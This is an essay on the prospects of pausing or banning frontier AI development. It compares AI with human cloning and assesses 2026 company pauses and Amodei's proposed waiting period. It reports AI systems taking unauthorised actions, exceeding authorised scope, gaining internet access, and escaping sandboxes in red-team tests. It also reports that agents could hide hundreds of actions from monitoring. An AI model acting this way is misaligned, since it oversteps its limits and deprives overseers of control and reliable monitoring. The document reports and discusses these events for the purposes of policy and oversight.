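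In 1997 someone could have used a version of the byproduct argument to predict cloned babies. The early steps all had a reward and brought the technique closer to working in humans. Yet there is still no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Dozens of countries banned the final step. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman but still allowed licensed research on cloned embryos. The bans have gaps, since the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding and the US Congress has never passed a federal ban.

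The most important difference between cloning and AI is that the final step in cloning would earn so little. Suppose, generously, that 10,000 couples a year would pay $200,000 each for a cloned child. That would bring in $2 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic took in every eleven days in the third quarter of 2026. Banning that step also did very little harm to medicine, because the animals and stem cells were valuable without a cloned baby. In AI, the later steps should bring larger rewards than the earlier ones. A system that does better research than any human should be worth far more than one that helps with typing.

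Cloning also created little rivalry between countries. Forgoing cloning does not weaken a country's army, and a clone of a great physicist would need about 25 years before they could do physics.

The final step in human cloning was also easy to identify. A doctor who places a cloned embryo in a womb knows she is taking that step, and if it goes wrong, she is responsible for what happens to a particular child. Animal experiments had shown that failure was likely, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. The closest equivalent in AI would be letting a system train its successor without human approval, but a company can approach that gradually, and most of the harm could fall on strangers.

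A ban on human cloning can survive a few violations. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, although most scientists condemned such experiments, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. If he had cloned someone instead, the result would have been one clone, but one violation of a ban on superintelligence could defeat the ban's whole purpose.

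The byproduct argument is consistent with the cloning case, because it requires every step to be rewarded and the last step in cloning was not. But the case does refute the cruder claim that profitable early steps are enough to bring about whatever they make possible. It also shows that governments can ban something people dislike within a few years when hardly anyone stands to lose much money.

### What AI developers stopped in 2026

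In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide, loosely modelled on agreements about nuclear missiles. Scientific American reported that Anthropic wanted the leading companies to take part and to show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not believe the call was genuine.

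Both companies nevertheless stopped or delayed some of their own work in the following months, without any such agreement.

| When | What the company held back | Reason it gave, or that the press reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities | Too dangerous for the public | The hold lasted about four months |
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for the first; the large run restarted on August 28 |
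| Summer | Anthropic: some training environments and new product features | Claude had taken unauthorised actions | Teams had to meet security criteria |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed after 11 days |
| October | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved |
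| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks' delay |
| November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Misuse detection was not good enough | On hold at the end of the month |

(Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.)

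The August entry for OpenAI comes from the company's *Path to Astra*, and the report about GPT-6.1 Astra from Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The other pauses are better documented. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the closed environments where its models train. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

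In September, while its frontier model training was paused, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network before resuming training.

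Those 11 days probably made the training safer, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

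#### What the six-week delay cost

Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of these because no incident forced it. The company used the time to move staff to safety work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees, in addition to dozens already transferred, and had built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft.

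Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10% and its release slips by the full six weeks, the delay would cost about $780 million. That is a large sum to give up voluntarily, but only a little over 1% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. Investors didn't seem worried, since the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though purchases by index funds may explain some of the rise.

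Anthropic's delay of one training run may have had even less effect on progress, because its researchers could keep working on methods for that run and later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

#### What kept going

The two companies and their competitors kept releasing models. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

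Holding back a release also may not slow research. A developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and METR's study suggested that unreleased models were behind much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If chips are scarce, withholding a model from customers leaves more of them for research. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, summarising an Axios report, says some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

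Nearly everything in the table is therefore a delay. The companies set conditions for resuming and then worked to meet them, which is sensible if the aim is to take the next step more safely. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a blocked step, since OpenAI shelved its release. But OpenAI only gave up selling that model. If a later model with the same abilities passes its tests, customers will get those abilities anyway.

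In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order blocked some sales but did not stop Anthropic from training better models. The reason for it was national security, and a government worried about national security may want its own country's AI to improve as fast as possible.

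### A waiting period before AI helps build its successor

Amodei's main legal proposal is a delay that would apply to every frontier developer. Developers could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later extend this period substantially. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day delay that exempts safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this delay over time.

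Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from speeding up too much. The comparison fits because a fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. The table shows how many generations of AI a developer could complete in a year if each new model could be used to develop the next only after a fixed wait. It assumes no progress during the wait.

| Days to build each generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
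|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait between generations would barely slow a developer that spends six months on each one. If AI could build its successor in a week, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations per year by more than nine-tenths. However fast research became, a 60-day wait would limit the sequence to about six generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to about 26.

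The real effect would be smaller, because the developer would still have its staff and its previous model during the wait. It would also depend on which models count as "significantly" more capable. Ten updates that each improve a model by 5% compound to a 63% improvement, yet no single update is much better than the one before. A workable law would have to compare each update with the last model that completed its wait.

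#### Whether it is long enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude almost worthless. If it takes six more generations before people can no longer stop AI from improving itself, the rule delays that point by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days. He argues that a company that might be on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. He therefore objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until OpenAI and others have to do the same.

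Lifland is more favourable to the idea and has used a model to make rough estimates of its effect. If a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively. He says the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

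Amodei can reply that the agency could lengthen the wait, and that even a short one gives people time to study a model before it helps build another. But in September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On Lifland's estimates, the initial wait would add less than six months. The rest would have to come from extensions or from Amodei's other proposals, which include letting the government block training and releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

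Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and that the United States would have to agree on a slowdown with China to get them. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up 29% to 83% of a lead that size if Chinese developers kept up their pace. It might use up less if they depend partly on copying American models, or if export controls on chips slowed them down. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first.

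#### Whether anyone can check it

The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's current promises. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining, and nobody publishes a log of what a new model does in its first 14 days. The blogger does believe there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

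A law could solve part of this by requiring companies to keep records and let inspectors see them. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit some. Zvi calls this an excellent commitment but says the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

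Records are also only as reliable as the monitoring they are based on. METR and Redwood found that agents at OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of actions. If agents can do that, a company could break the rule without knowing it.

The exemption for safety work is harder to enforce than the length of the wait. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that research on aligning models and understanding how they work can also make them more capable. A developer could run such a project in good faith during the wait and end up with a better successor. Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge which projects qualify. That might work for obvious cases, but the evaluator would have to decide before anyone knew the results of the research.

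#### Whether it would hold back useful research

A few weeks before Amodei proposed the longer wait, Ball argued against banning the use of AI in AI research. He fears that such bans would delay new medicines and materials and hamper safety work.

A waiting period avoids much of this. Customers could still use the new model to design drugs, safety researchers could use it from the first day, and capability researchers could continue with the previous model. But the next, better model would arrive a few months later than it otherwise would have. That delay could be a serious loss for someone with an incurable disease, and it has to be weighed against whatever people learn from the extra time.

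Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator instead. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks Amodei has said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that such rules let established companies shut out newcomers. The rules would apply only at or near the frontier, so most startups would escape them. But a company trying to catch up with Anthropic would bear the same cost with less money. Exempting that company would not help much, since it could then take the step the others had to delay.

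### From a delay to a ban

OpenAI and Anthropic both say there are circumstances in which they would stop for good. In a statement in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, OpenAI says it would rather give up on superintelligence than build a version that takes away people's control of their future. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But neither company has said what evidence would convince it, and Zvi doubts that Anthropic would recognise such evidence and act on it.

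Some politicians want to take the decision away from the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for anyone who develops superintelligence, and a Democratic congresswoman has also called for a ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. These proposals resemble the laws against human cloning, but superintelligence has far more money behind it. If legislators banned only the finished superintelligence, prosecutors might have nobody to charge until it was too late, so the law would have to forbid some earlier step that is profitable and looks fairly ordinary.

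A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress in October was much narrower than Amodei's November proposals. Tech Trenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a law might stop an obviously dangerous model, but it would do little about a long series of models that each looked safe enough when its developer asked to continue. The November proposals include a waiting period, but Amodei named no sponsor for it and offered no text for a bill.
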